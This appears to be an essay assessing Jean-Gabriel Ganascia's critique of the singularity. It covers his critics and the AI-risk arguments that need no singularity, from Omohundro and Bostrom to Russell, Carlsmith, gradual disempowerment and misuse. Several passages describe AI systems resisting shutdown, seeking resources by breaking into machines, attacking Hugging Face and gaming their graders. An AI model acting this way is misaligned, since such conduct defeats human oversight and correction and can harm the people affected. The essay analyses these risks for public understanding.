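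Dumouchel is more careful than Ganascia about the future. He notes that a person is always in one place and has a stake in what they know there. Someone who looks up the time of the next bus may miss it, while a computer that works out the same time isn't trying to catch it. He connects this with responsibility, since one can blame or punish an individual who has something at stake. But he says that such differences reflect how people have chosen to build today's systems, and he leaves open whether later ones could come closer to human intelligence.

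### French readers and English readers

The book drew attention for longer in French than in English. Eight years after it appeared, Leroux and Larivée in Quebec used it as the starting point for an essay. In English it mostly appears as a reference. Dumouchel and the English translation of Fournier's review both cite the French edition, and La Réserve Magazine gives the French title with a translation in brackets. None of them mentions an English edition.

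English-speaking readers have mostly met Ganascia through interviews and his short article in The UNESCO Courier. These give his conclusions with much less of the reasoning, so a reader may learn that he sees no existential threat but not why he thinks the forecasters lack evidence, which is his stronger argument.

### Too moderate for the radicals

The harshest response came from Pièces et main d'œuvre, a group of radical critics of technology from Grenoble who dislike AI far more than Ganascia does. Their pamphlet *Le Jean-Gabriel illustré* is undated but apparently from the spring of 2022, since its narrator discovers that Ganascia has just published another book, *Servitude virtuelle*. It opens with the dictionary entry for *ganache*, a word that comes from the Italian *ganascia*, "jaw", and also means a stupid person. The narrator then makes fun of Ganascia's paunch, glasses and bow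 ties.

The pamphlet makes a political argument along with its insults. The narrator describes Ganascia as a lukewarm technocrat who adjusts to Le Monde as a thermometer adjusts to the temperature of a room. The friend who asked for the pamphlet calls his work *critique d'accompagnement*, criticism that accompanies a technology without hindering it. They think his ethics makes the technology look responsible and weakens more radical objections. The narrator cites the cover of *Servitude virtuelle*, which shows a hammer breaking a smartphone. He thinks the publisher borrowed a Luddite image for a book that does not call for getting rid of smartphones.

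This is a serious charge against any expert who sits on ethics committees. If a committee discusses only how to build something and never whether to build it, its main effect may be to make the project respectable. The description of Ganascia is partly right. He rejected Musk's brain implants outright, but he asked only for careful thought about facial recognition, and autonomous weapons hardly alarmed him. The narrator is wrong, though, to say that Ganascia always avoids conclusions, since "no existential threat to humanity" is a bold one.

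A larger weakness of the pamphlet is that the narrator hasn't read *Le mythe de la singularité*, as he cheerfully admits. He picked it from a list on Wikipedia, partly because the title looked flashy, then found none of Ganascia's books in three bookshops and ordered it at a fourth. He hasn't read it, so he says nothing about Moore's law or autonomy. He guesses, without offering evidence, that Ganascia turned to ethics because his technical work had no impact. Ganascia also relies on guesses about motive when he accuses Altman, but he makes other arguments too.

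The narrator nearly turned the job down because he thought there were more dangerous people to attack, namely the "oracular" technocrats who work to make their own prophecies come true. Ganascia accuses much the same people of spreading a myth, but Pièces et main d'œuvre see the prophecy as a plan. This is a better objection to Ganascia than anything the narrator says about him. If rich companies are trying to build the machine they predict, it is less comforting to learn that they had no scientific basis for predicting it, because they may make the prediction come true anyway.

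Ganascia doesn't seem to have pleased transhumanists either. The narrator had found a note on Ganascia's novel by the treasurer of the French transhumanist association, and it gave him the impression that the movement's hardliners despised both Ganascia and his work.

### Did the singularity arrive on 14 March 2023?

Paul Jorion, a Belgian anthropologist and economist, says that the event Ganascia calls a myth has already happened. Jorion worked on AI at British Telecom around 1990 and later co-founded Pribor, a three-person company that hopes to build "self-aware machines". His book *L'avènement de la singularité*, published in March 2024, dates the singularity to 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4.

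He has explained what he means by this in several ways. In L'Écho's *With AI, we have created something that is more intelligent* (2024), he described a moment when AI progresses exponentially and quickly surpasses human intelligence because it can program itself. He told a regional press agency that people lose control of technology once something more intelligent exists that can make decisions (Ribot, 2024, *With AI, we have invented a machine that is more intelligent*). In a May 2024 video, he spoke of AIs that talk to each other and need human views less and less. Jorion (2025) republished the transcript in *La Singularité* the following January. GPT-4 met none of these conditions in March 2023.

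GPT-4 didn't program itself, because people at OpenAI designed and trained it. Jorion's evidence for self-programming comes from the game of Go. AlphaGo studied human games, and in 2017 a successor that knew only the rules beat it by 100 games to 0. (Jorion calls the successor AlphaZero, but the program with that record was AlphaGo Zero.) If that counts as self-programming, the singularity arrived more than five years before Jorion's date. GPT-4 is also more like AlphaGo than its successor, since it learned from human writing. Ganascia remarks that every learning machine rewrites its own program, and by that standard the singularity would have arrived decades earlier.

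Good's definition is harder to meet, because it covers every intellectual activity. Jorion told L'Écho that he had explained to the machine how the French poet Jacques Prévert worked, and that on the third try it wrote a better poem than Prévert's. Even if he is right, writing poetry is only one intellectual activity, and he had coached the machine. GPT-4 did badly in programming contests and couldn't have produced the mathematical proofs of 2026. It also isn't known to have played a part in designing its successor comparable to the one OpenAI's researchers now credit to Codex.

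Vinge's forecast closely fits the date of 14 March 2023, which falls about two weeks before the thirtieth anniversary of his talk. Jorion (2023) published extracts from the talk in French in *Comment s'imaginait-on la Singularité il y a trente ans ?*, including the sentence that gives Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030. The extracts leave out Vinge's account of how the world would look if the singularity wasn't coming.

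Vinge also expected a runaway in which each improvement took less time than the last. OpenAI released GPT-3 in mid-2020, GPT-4 about 33 months later and GPT-5 about 29 months after that. Version numbers are a crude measure, but these intervals don't look like a runaway. There is a better case that one began in 2026, when AI started to speed up AI research noticeably, but even that is unproven.

People hadn't lost control in 2023 either, at least over the product. Within three weeks of GPT-4's release, Italy's data protection authority forced OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT from the country, where it was unavailable for about four weeks. One regulator can't control where the whole technology is going, as Jorion could answer, but the same was true of cars and the internet.

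Jorion's example of machines talking to each other was a thought experiment in which he asked Ribot to imagine a conversation between two AIs, both already more intelligent than people. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did talk to each other on a large scale, but more than three years after Jorion's date.

Jorion's most revealing evidence is his own experience in May 2024. He had been working on P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. He asked Claude to split into a good cop and a bad cop and argue with him, gave the results to GPT-4, and took GPT-4's comments back to Claude. That weekend he considered starting on another subject but decided not to bother, because he expected the next GPT to make his effort pointless. He concluded that human beings are "very much out of the race".

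A gardener who hears that a neighbour will lend him a digger next month may also put down his spade, because he expects the digger to be better. But he will still have to drive it and decide where to dig. Jorion likewise chose the question in his experiment, and the AIs talked to each other only because he carried the messages.

Some of what he says supports Ganascia's comparison with religion, since hope of rescue by a higher power is easier to find there than in Vinge or Good. He told L'Écho that people had achieved something "only gods could do", and he illustrated his extracts from Vinge with AI-generated pictures of a benevolent, almighty ruler. He told Ribot that after a period of deep pessimism about the world, he thought "the cavalry has arrived" when GPT-4 appeared.

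Neither interview mentions Ganascia, but Jorion agrees with him on one important point. He told Ribot that people who want to create panic claim AI has every interest in wiping out humans as vermin, and that he doesn't consider this a serious argument. He didn't explain why. Ganascia's reason is that he thinks machines have no will of their own. Jorion would need a different reason, because he believes they are conscious, more intelligent than people and already beyond human control.

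## Does the critique answer arguments for AI risk that need no singularity?

Jorion believes in the singularity and expects no harm from it. Many researchers who now warn about AI reject both views. They think machines could do enormous damage, but they don't rely on Kurzweil's curve or on a hope of living forever. Ganascia wrote in 2018 that machines pose no existential threat, so his critique has to answer these researchers too. Five of their arguments have been especially influential, and one was in print well before *Le mythe de la singularité*.

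### The same means for almost any end

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot could do harm. In his view, if it planned well enough and had no goal except winning, it would resist shutdown, because it could not win games while switched off. It would also try to get more computing power, if necessary by breaking into other machines. Nobody would have to program it to do either. Nick Bostrom combined this argument with a claim about goals in his paper *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

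1. Intelligence, in the sense of skill at finding means to an end, can go with almost any final goal.
2. For most final goals, it helps to keep operating and to have more resources.
3. A machine that plans well enough will find these means and use them, unless its goal or its makers prevent it.
4. People need the same resources, and may want to switch the machine off.
5. So a very capable machine with a badly chosen goal will probably come into conflict with people, and it may win.

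The orthogonality thesis is Bostrom's name for the claim that an agent's goals are independent of its intelligence. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals have the same intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources and continuing to operate.

A small example shows why shutdown is a poor choice for most goals. Suppose a machine must choose between two doors. The left door leads to shutdown, and the right door lets the machine pick any of three other outcomes. If its goal gives each of the four outcomes a random score, the best one lies behind the right door three times out of four. With 99 outcomes behind the right door, it does so 99 per cent of the time. The right door is usually better because it keeps more options open, even though none of these goals includes survival. Alex Turner and colleagues proved general results of this kind in *Optimal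 Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021).

The argument's weak point is that nobody gives a machine a random goal. Developers train their models to be helpful, and people set them tasks that end. A car told to drive to the swimming pool, for example, gains nothing from more fuel once it has parked. So the argument shows that some machines would be dangerous, but not how likely companies are to build them.

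According to an essay on Bostrom by the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, such a machine might seem ruthless only because people, perhaps without knowing it, stand in the way of its objectives. It wouldn't revolt on purpose like the robots in science fiction.

Ganascia and Bostrom both deny that intelligence brings motives with it, but they disagree about whether a machine with no motives of its own is therefore safe. Ganascia follows Pascal in separating thought from will, and concludes that a machine can become much better at thinking without ever wanting to harm us. Bostrom, who separates intelligence from goals, concludes that a machine can improve in this way without ever acquiring a good goal.

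### Did the 2017 book answer Bostrom?

Ganascia may have replied to this argument in the book, but other people's accounts of it mention Bostrom without describing a reply. The publisher's summary, in the catalogue of the Bibliothèques numériques de la Défense, groups Bostrom with Kurzweil among those who extravagantly proclaim that the singularity is imminent. Leroux and Larivée only list him among the forecasters, and Henne's review in Le Monde doesn't report a reply to him either.

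The summary describes Bostrom inaccurately. He wrote in *Superintelligence* that his argument doesn't assume that a breakthrough is near, or that anyone can say precisely when it will come. He also avoided the word "singularity", partly because it had acquired an "almost millenarian" aura. This is one of Ganascia's main complaints, and Bostrom made it three years before Ganascia's book appeared.

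There is still some reason to group Bostrom with Kurzweil, since Bostrom helped found the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. But transhumanists disagree about the danger. Ben Goertzel, who helped make the term "AGI" respectable and wants to build such a machine, discusses Bostrom's book at length in a paper with the same main title, *Superintelligence* (Goertzel, 2015). He reports that Bostrom argues for heavy regulation, and perhaps for limiting advanced AI development to a small set of government-approved researchers, which would be an odd policy for someone eager for the singularity.

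Ganascia's general answer, in The UNESCO Courier, is that machines remain tied to the objectives we have assigned to them, but another group of critics sees that tie as the problem.

### The machine that does what people told it to do

Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, set out their case in *Human Compatible* (2019).

1. Engineers build a machine by giving it an objective, and they count it as better the more fully it achieves that objective.
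2. Nobody can write down everything that people care about.
3. A machine that optimizes strongly will sacrifice whatever its objective leaves out, if this raises its score even slightly.
4. So an incomplete objective does more harm as the machine becomes more capable.

In one of Russell's examples, people ask a system to reverse the acidification of the oceans. It does exactly what they asked, but the chemical reaction it uses consumes a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

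A better machine can give a worse result when its objective is bad. Suppose a delivery company has 100 hours of work a week, now split evenly between driving and vehicle safety checks, and scores its planning software only on deliveries. A weak program that tries only small changes might move to 55 hours of driving and 45 of checks, and hardly anyone would notice. A strong program with the same objective would immediately find the plan with the best score, 100 hours of driving and no checks, and the flaw in the objective would be obvious.

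Leroux and Larivée give a real example, though they use it to argue that people must supervise the training of a model carefully. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from messages on Twitter, began making racist remarks in less than 24 hours. Tay had no will, and the damage was small mainly because it could only post messages.

Russell's argument is harder for Ganascia to answer than Bostrom's, because Ganascia accepts that people supply the objective. The ethical programs he described to Visionary Marketing, which choose the action that best fits the rules they were given, also come close to the design that worries Russell. If the rules leave something out, nothing in such a program protects it.

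Russell's remedy is to make the machine uncertain about what people want, so that it has a reason to let them stop it. Suppose that an action has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the owner and a 20 per cent chance of costing 20. If the machine goes ahead, the expected value is

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.

If it first asks an owner who knows the true value and will forbid the harmful action, the expected value is

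0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

A machine that is certain of an action's value gains nothing by asking its owner. Russell's approach works only if the machine really is uncertain and the owner judges well, and neither is easy to guarantee. But Russell shares Ganascia's demand that people must stay in control. He was trying to find a way to engineer that control, which he thinks is an unsolved problem.

### Six premises and a probability

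In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the danger. He considered systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they model the world well enough to predict what they could gain from power over it. He then gave a probability to each of six premises, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

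| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| People will have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use will seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
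| This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The conclusion is that all six things will happen. Multiplying the probabilities gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05,

or about one chance in twenty. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

Carlsmith admits that his figures are his own judgements. He couldn't calculate them from observed frequencies, because there is no set of past cases in which to count disasters. Ganascia's question about what entitles a forecaster to make a prediction therefore applies here too. It applies with less force than it did to Kurzweil, because Carlsmith doesn't claim that a curve proves anything, and his estimate leaves a 95 per cent chance that no such disaster happens.

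His method has the advantage of requiring critics to say which premise is wrong. Ganascia's view that machines stay within the objectives people give them seems to challenge the premise about unintended power-seeking. Lowering the 40 per cent in that row to 4 per cent would reduce the total to about 0.5 per cent. But the row is about how hard it is to engineer safe systems, which can't be determined from a definition of autonomy.

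Events since 2021 have made the table's first two probabilities, for feasibility and incentives, look too low. By late 2026, AI agents were planning for days and finding proofs that the best specialists had failed to find, and companies were spending enormous sums to build more of them. If those two premises are now nearly certain and Carlsmith's other numbers stay the same, the combined probability is about 10 per cent. This is only a rough correction, because the systems of 2026 may not fully meet his description.

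### Losing influence without a fight

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues described how people could lose control even if no machine tries to take it.

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation.
2. AI will become a cheaper and better substitute for people in most of these roles.
3. Competition will push companies and governments to make the substitution, including those that would rather not.
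4. People who lose economic weight will find it harder to defend themselves politically, and political losses will make it harder to recover the economic ones.
5. So humanity could slowly and permanently lose its influence over the future.

This might work much as it does in countries that live on oil revenue, where a government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes has less reason to listen to them. Suppose a state gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes connected with wages. A general strike would threaten most of its budget. If automation lowers that share to 10 per cent, the same strike would threaten only a small part of it. Citizens would still have the vote, but they would have lost one way of putting pressure on the government.

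Ganascia comes closest to agreeing here. He had already described the power of digital companies as a new feudalism, and wondered whether people would keep their freedom to decide once they relied on better-informed systems. The French site Numerama raises similar concerns in *L’IA pourrait-elle vraiment provoquer la disparition de l’humanité ?* (2026), which compares five scenarios, including nuclear war and an AI that turns the planet into paperclip factories, and suggests that the most credible danger may be AI's effects on society, such as unemployment, disinformation and division.

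Ganascia thinks power goes to the owners. Kulveit and colleagues think the owners may lose it too, because a company head who insists on understanding every decision will fall behind a rival who lets the machines decide. Ganascia's conviction that humanity always keeps its power over its decisions doesn't answer this point about competition.

A better reply is that governments have sometimes acted in time, as when they stopped Facebook's currency. Kulveit and colleagues can't show that political correction will fail this time, and they wrote the paper partly to encourage such correction.

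### An obedient machine in the wrong hands

The argument from misuse is the simplest.

1. AI gives many people the ability to do large-scale harm that once required rare experts.
2. A few of these people will want to do it.
3. Defences won't improve fast enough to make up for this.
4. So the chance of a catastrophe will rise.

If N people have the necessary skill and each has an independent chance p of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster that year is

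1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is one in 10,000, the chance of at least one attack is about 1 per cent for 100 people and about 63 per cent for 10,000. These figures are invented, and experts may be more or less likely than other people to attack. Attackers need materials as well as knowledge, and defenders can use AI too. But the formula shows why a small change in who has access can matter more than any change in how wicked people are.

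Ganascia's distinction between kinds of autonomy doesn't make deliberate misuse less worrying, because a perfectly obedient machine is the most useful kind for a murderer. He wouldn't disagree. When an interviewer from Visionary Marketing asked whether the "pseudo-intelligence" of machines was less dangerous than the harmful intelligence of humans, he answered "Absolutely!" and quoted a line he attributed to Ray Bradbury about being afraid of people rather than robots.

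In *Les risques de l'IA*, a study for the French institute Ifri, Pajot (2024) treats the singularity as a myth but still takes AI risks seriously. He suspects that some companies use distant risks to distract regulators, but calls it legitimate to worry about what generative AI could do to public information, cybersecurity and biotechnology.

Ganascia still fears the few people who own the technology, while the argument from misuse is also about the many who might get hold of it, and this difference in emphasis could matter for policy. Publishing a model's weights, for example, takes power away from the owners but also gives everyone a copy that nobody can recall. Pajot describes the dispute over open models as one between rival stories about safety and market concentration, and both sides have a point.

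### Which arguments depend on what Ganascia attacks?

| Argument | Moore's law? | A sudden break? | Consciousness or will? | Transhumanist hopes? | What it does require |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental convergence | No | No, but a break makes it worse | No, but the machine must pursue a goal persistently | No | Very good planning |
| Misspecified objectives | No | No | No | No | Strong optimization of an incomplete goal |
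| Carlsmith's six premises | No | No | No, but the machine must plan and understand its situation | No | Machines with powerful skills by 2070 |
| Gradual loss of influence | No, but AI must be cheap | No | No | No | Machines that can replace most workers |
| Misuse | No | No | Only in the person who uses the machine | No | Dangerous skills in many hands |

The column on consciousness and will is the hardest to fill in. If Ganascia uses "will" to mean the capacity to choose one's own ends, none of the five arguments requires a machine to have one. He might instead mean any persistent pursuit of a goal, which Bostrom's and Carlsmith's arguments do require. But whether machines have a will in that sense has to be settled by observing their behavior, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face would be some evidence that they can.

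Bostrom thought that a fast rise from human-level AI to superintelligence was more likely than a slow one, and that a single machine might then gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. If the rise is slow, people will see smaller accidents first and can learn from them. Showing that progress must be gradual would therefore weaken Bostrom's scenario considerably, but a machine would still benefit from having resources and staying in operation.

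Gradual progress can still surprise people. Andler and Khamassi write that AI burst into public awareness as suddenly as a summer storm, although it resulted from long theoretical and technological development.

Cheaper computing would speed up the gradual loss of human influence, but Moore's law is only one way for that to happen. Most of the growth in AI since 2017 came from spending, and better algorithms added to it.

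Transhumanism affects how bad Bostrom thinks extinction would be. He counts the people alive now and also a possible future with at least 10^58 human lives, lived as simulated minds in computers. A reader who finds this absurd can leave out the simulated lives and still object to the death of eight billion people.

Some writers mix these arguments with the singularity. In *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) restate Good and Bostrom, and sensibly argue that the danger comes from a machine's indifference rather than from anger or revenge. But they also write that people would remain competitors of a machine with an IQ of 200 and become "invisible" to one with an IQ of 1,000. IQ scores compare people with each other, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A score of 1,000 would be 60 standard deviations above the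 average, far beyond what any test could measure. They calculate that humans would then make up 0.0001 per cent of "total optimization capacity", but this only repeats their assumption that the machine is a million times more capable.

El Louadi and Ben Romdhane concede that nobody has observed a machine improving itself without human help. They then argue that when exponential growth escapes our understanding, "everything becomes conceivable, including what has not yet been observed". Ganascia's critique applies fully to this argument, but it doesn't answer their point about indifference, which doesn't depend on exponential growth.

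### Is intelligence too varied to be general?

Ganascia partly addressed this question in the October 2024 interview, where he said that the singularity, AGI and superintelligence are linked but different notions. He described the singularity as a moment when machines take over or people merge with them, AGI as the idea that machines will one day emulate all human cognitive functions, and superintelligence as Bostrom's name for the point at which machines surpass those functions.

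Ganascia distinguishes these notions more carefully than many other writers. A Quillette article (2024) on Bostrom's book, ten years after its publication, lists "singularity", "strong AI" and AGI as other names for superintelligence. The podcast notes for Zoom Tech's *La super-intelligence est-elle déjà parmi nous ?*, from November 2026, distinguish them much as Ganascia does. But if the notions are different, showing that the singularity is a myth doesn't show that the other two are, so he needs a separate argument.

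Ganascia separately argued that intelligence is plural. He cited the American psychologist Howard Gardner, who proposed that people have several intelligences, such as musical and spatial ones. He added that brain imaging shows patterns of activity that differ between people, depending on their upbringing and genes. He took this variation to suggest that intelligence can't be general.

The conclusion doesn't follow. Physical fitness also varies from person to person, but it still makes sense to call someone generally fit. Psychologists have known for more than a century that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and Gardner's theory has never had much experimental support. Even if Gardner is right about people, AGI doesn't have to be a single faculty. It could be a collection of different abilities, just as a department store is general because it sells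 many kinds of goods.

Ganascia then conceded that machines may well emulate each cognitive capacity better than humans do, but said this wouldn't make them more intelligent than us, because they have no consciousness. Someone worried about AI can accept his use of "intelligent", since none of the five arguments depends on calling the machine intelligent. A machine that surpassed us in every capacity would be more than capable enough for all five to apply.

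In fact, danger requires less than that. Let D be the set of abilities that a particular kind of harm requires, c_i the level of ability i that is sufficient for it, and m_i the machine's level. The machine is able to do the harm if

m_i ≥ c_i for every i in D.

Good's ultraintelligent machine has to beat people at every intellectual activity, but D may contain only a few of these activities. Breaking into a company's computers, for example, requires finding flaws, writing code and keeping track of a plan, but not a sense of humour, which Ganascia once named as the one thing machines might be unable to reproduce.

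His point about plurality is more helpful against the largest dangers. Taking over a country would require many abilities, and one bad gap could spoil the attempt. A plan with ten necessary steps works about 90 per cent of the time if each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time. If the machine has only a 5 per cent chance at one of the steps, the plan's chance of success drops below 5 per cent. According to Zoom Tech, Yann LeCun still stresses that current systems can't do physical and practical tasks that a child learns naturally. That could be such a gap, unless the machine can pay or persuade people to do the physical work.

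Uneven abilities also make the danger harder to see coming. Someone waiting for a machine that can do everything may miss one that has only the six or seven abilities it needs to be dangerous. Zoom Tech suggests judging progress by a system's performance, range of skills and autonomy, which is more useful than asking whether AGI has arrived.

Ganascia also told Visionary Marketing that he enjoyed making chatbots fail at slightly altered logic puzzles. These were fair tests in 2024, but they are weak evidence about systems that have since proved famous conjectures. Later replies from him to these particular arguments are hard to find, so it would be unfair to treat the interview as his view of 2026 systems.

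### The pause letter

Ganascia objected most firmly to the open letter of March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, an organization concerned with large-scale risks. He read the signatories as demanding a stop to generative AI because it might threaten us, and said that in all his years of work on AI he had never seen a "non-human mind".

The letter's request was narrower than Ganascia remembered. According to Mila (2023), the Quebec AI institute that Yoshua Bengio founded, several hundred signatories wanted laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. People could have kept using the existing systems. Ganascia also counted Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories, but Hinton didn't sign this letter. Two months later, he and Sam Altman signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction.

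Ganascia's reaction to the phrase "non-human minds" is understandable, and an essay in La Vie des idées (2025) also finds the mythology of the singularity in the letter. But the phrase came from a series of questions, and others in the series were about propaganda and job losses. The signatories added that such decisions must not be left to "unelected tech leaders". Ganascia has said the same for years, and he could have supported a pause for that reason without believing in non-human minds. He might still have thought a pause unworkable, or distrusted Musk's signature.

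### Why Bengio changed his mind

A year earlier, Bengio had sounded very much like Ganascia. In early 2022, the Montreal newspaper La Presse printed predictions that AI would surpass the human brain by 2029 and be a billion times smarter by mid-century. Bengio replied in a blog post called *Superintelligence* that such forecasts had no scientific basis. Research can stagnate for a long time or jump ahead after a breakthrough, and he thought that the more precise a prediction seemed, the less people should trust it. He added that some people had damaged their scientific credibility by announcing, like Nostradamus, a precise date for superintelligence.

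He was already less sceptical than Ganascia about what is possible. He saw no reason why people couldn't build machines at least as intelligent as themselves, since our brains are machines too, and he was confident that some would be smarter. He doubted only that they would be wildly smarter, because many computing problems run into "an exponential wall of difficulty". A machine has since disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which shows that the wall is lower than most experts believed. In any case, people face the same wall, so it doesn't protect them from a machine that is moderately better at the problems that can be solved.

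Bengio signed the letter in 2023. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he explained that there had been an "unexpected acceleration" and that he probably wouldn't have signed a year earlier. He wrote that AI systems could now fool people into thinking they were talking to another person, and that there was no guarantee that nobody would develop dangerous autonomous systems in the foreseeable future.

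In 2022 Bengio had argued that governments should start regulating AI immediately because nobody knows how fast it will advance. The surprise of the following year made that uncertainty more pressing, but it didn't lead him to believe in a singularity with a set date. Ganascia and Bengio agree that nobody can calculate the date. Ganascia concludes that people should stop announcing the event, and Bengio that they should prepare for it early. Both conclusions are reasonable and they are compatible, but if a danger is possible and its date is unknown, Ganascia's advice isn't enough by itself.

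### Science fiction, or bad engineering?

Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who now works at Inria, the French computing research institute, is among the newer defenders of the sceptical case. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview for Libération (Cerf, 2026), he calls superintelligence "a science-fiction term", though he doesn't call it absurd. He thinks discussing it occasionally is harmless, but that it does a great deal of harm when it dominates public debate.

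According to Jordan, Hinton reasons that scientists have understood how the brain works, that they can reproduce it in silicon and copy it at will, and that the copies can pool what they learn, which leads to exponential growth and superintelligence. Jordan finds none of these steps credible. The claim about the brain is certainly doubtful, but companies already run thousands of copies of the same model every day, and OpenAI's test in July involved tens of thousands of agents. Hinton's supposed reasoning also has little to do with the five arguments above, which don't require anyone to understand the brain.

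Jordan blames the attack on Hugging Face mainly on bad engineering. He says OpenAI let the agents do whatever they wanted and encouraged them, and that chemical engineers would never have allowed explosions just to see how bad they could get. The agents did not quite have permission to do anything, since each was supposed to work alone. But the comparison with chemistry is good. Chemical plants have no will, yet nobody dismisses a chemist's warning of an explosion as science fiction. The industry has strict standards because careless engineering has killed thousands of people.

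Jordan's diagnosis is compatible with Russell's argument. Giving a powerful optimizer an incomplete objective is bad engineering, and Russell argues that nobody yet knows how to do that engineering properly. Jordan would have a stronger case for calm if he could show that ordinary good practice would prevent such incidents, however capable the agents become.

### How dangerous are the machines of 2026?

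More than 100 experts, chaired by Bengio, produced the second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026. It sorts the risks into misuse, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole, with loss of control among the malfunctions. The experts disagreed about how likely loss of control is. They judged that current systems lacked the necessary abilities but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

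Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, was much more alarmed by November. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) reports that he told an audience in Toronto there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". His reason is a version of the argument about misspecified objectives. Training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and the models are learning to exploit the grading.

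Ganascia's critique helps separate the parts of this warning. The three years are a forecast, and one may ask what supports Christiano's number rather than ten or thirty. The claim that AI systems learn to game their grading concerns how training works, and people can test it now. There is already some evidence for it, since the July agents spent much of their effort on fooling a scorer. Whether a habit of cheating on tests would lead to a takeover is much less certain.

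In October 2026, METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system in effect pursues and what its makers or users want. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but it thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

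For the models that METR considered, Ganascia's conclusion that machines pose no existential threat was probably still right in July 2026. His reason was that machines have no will of their own, which would protect people however capable the machines became. METR's reason gives much less protection because it depends on the models' limited capabilities, which every company in the industry is working to increase.
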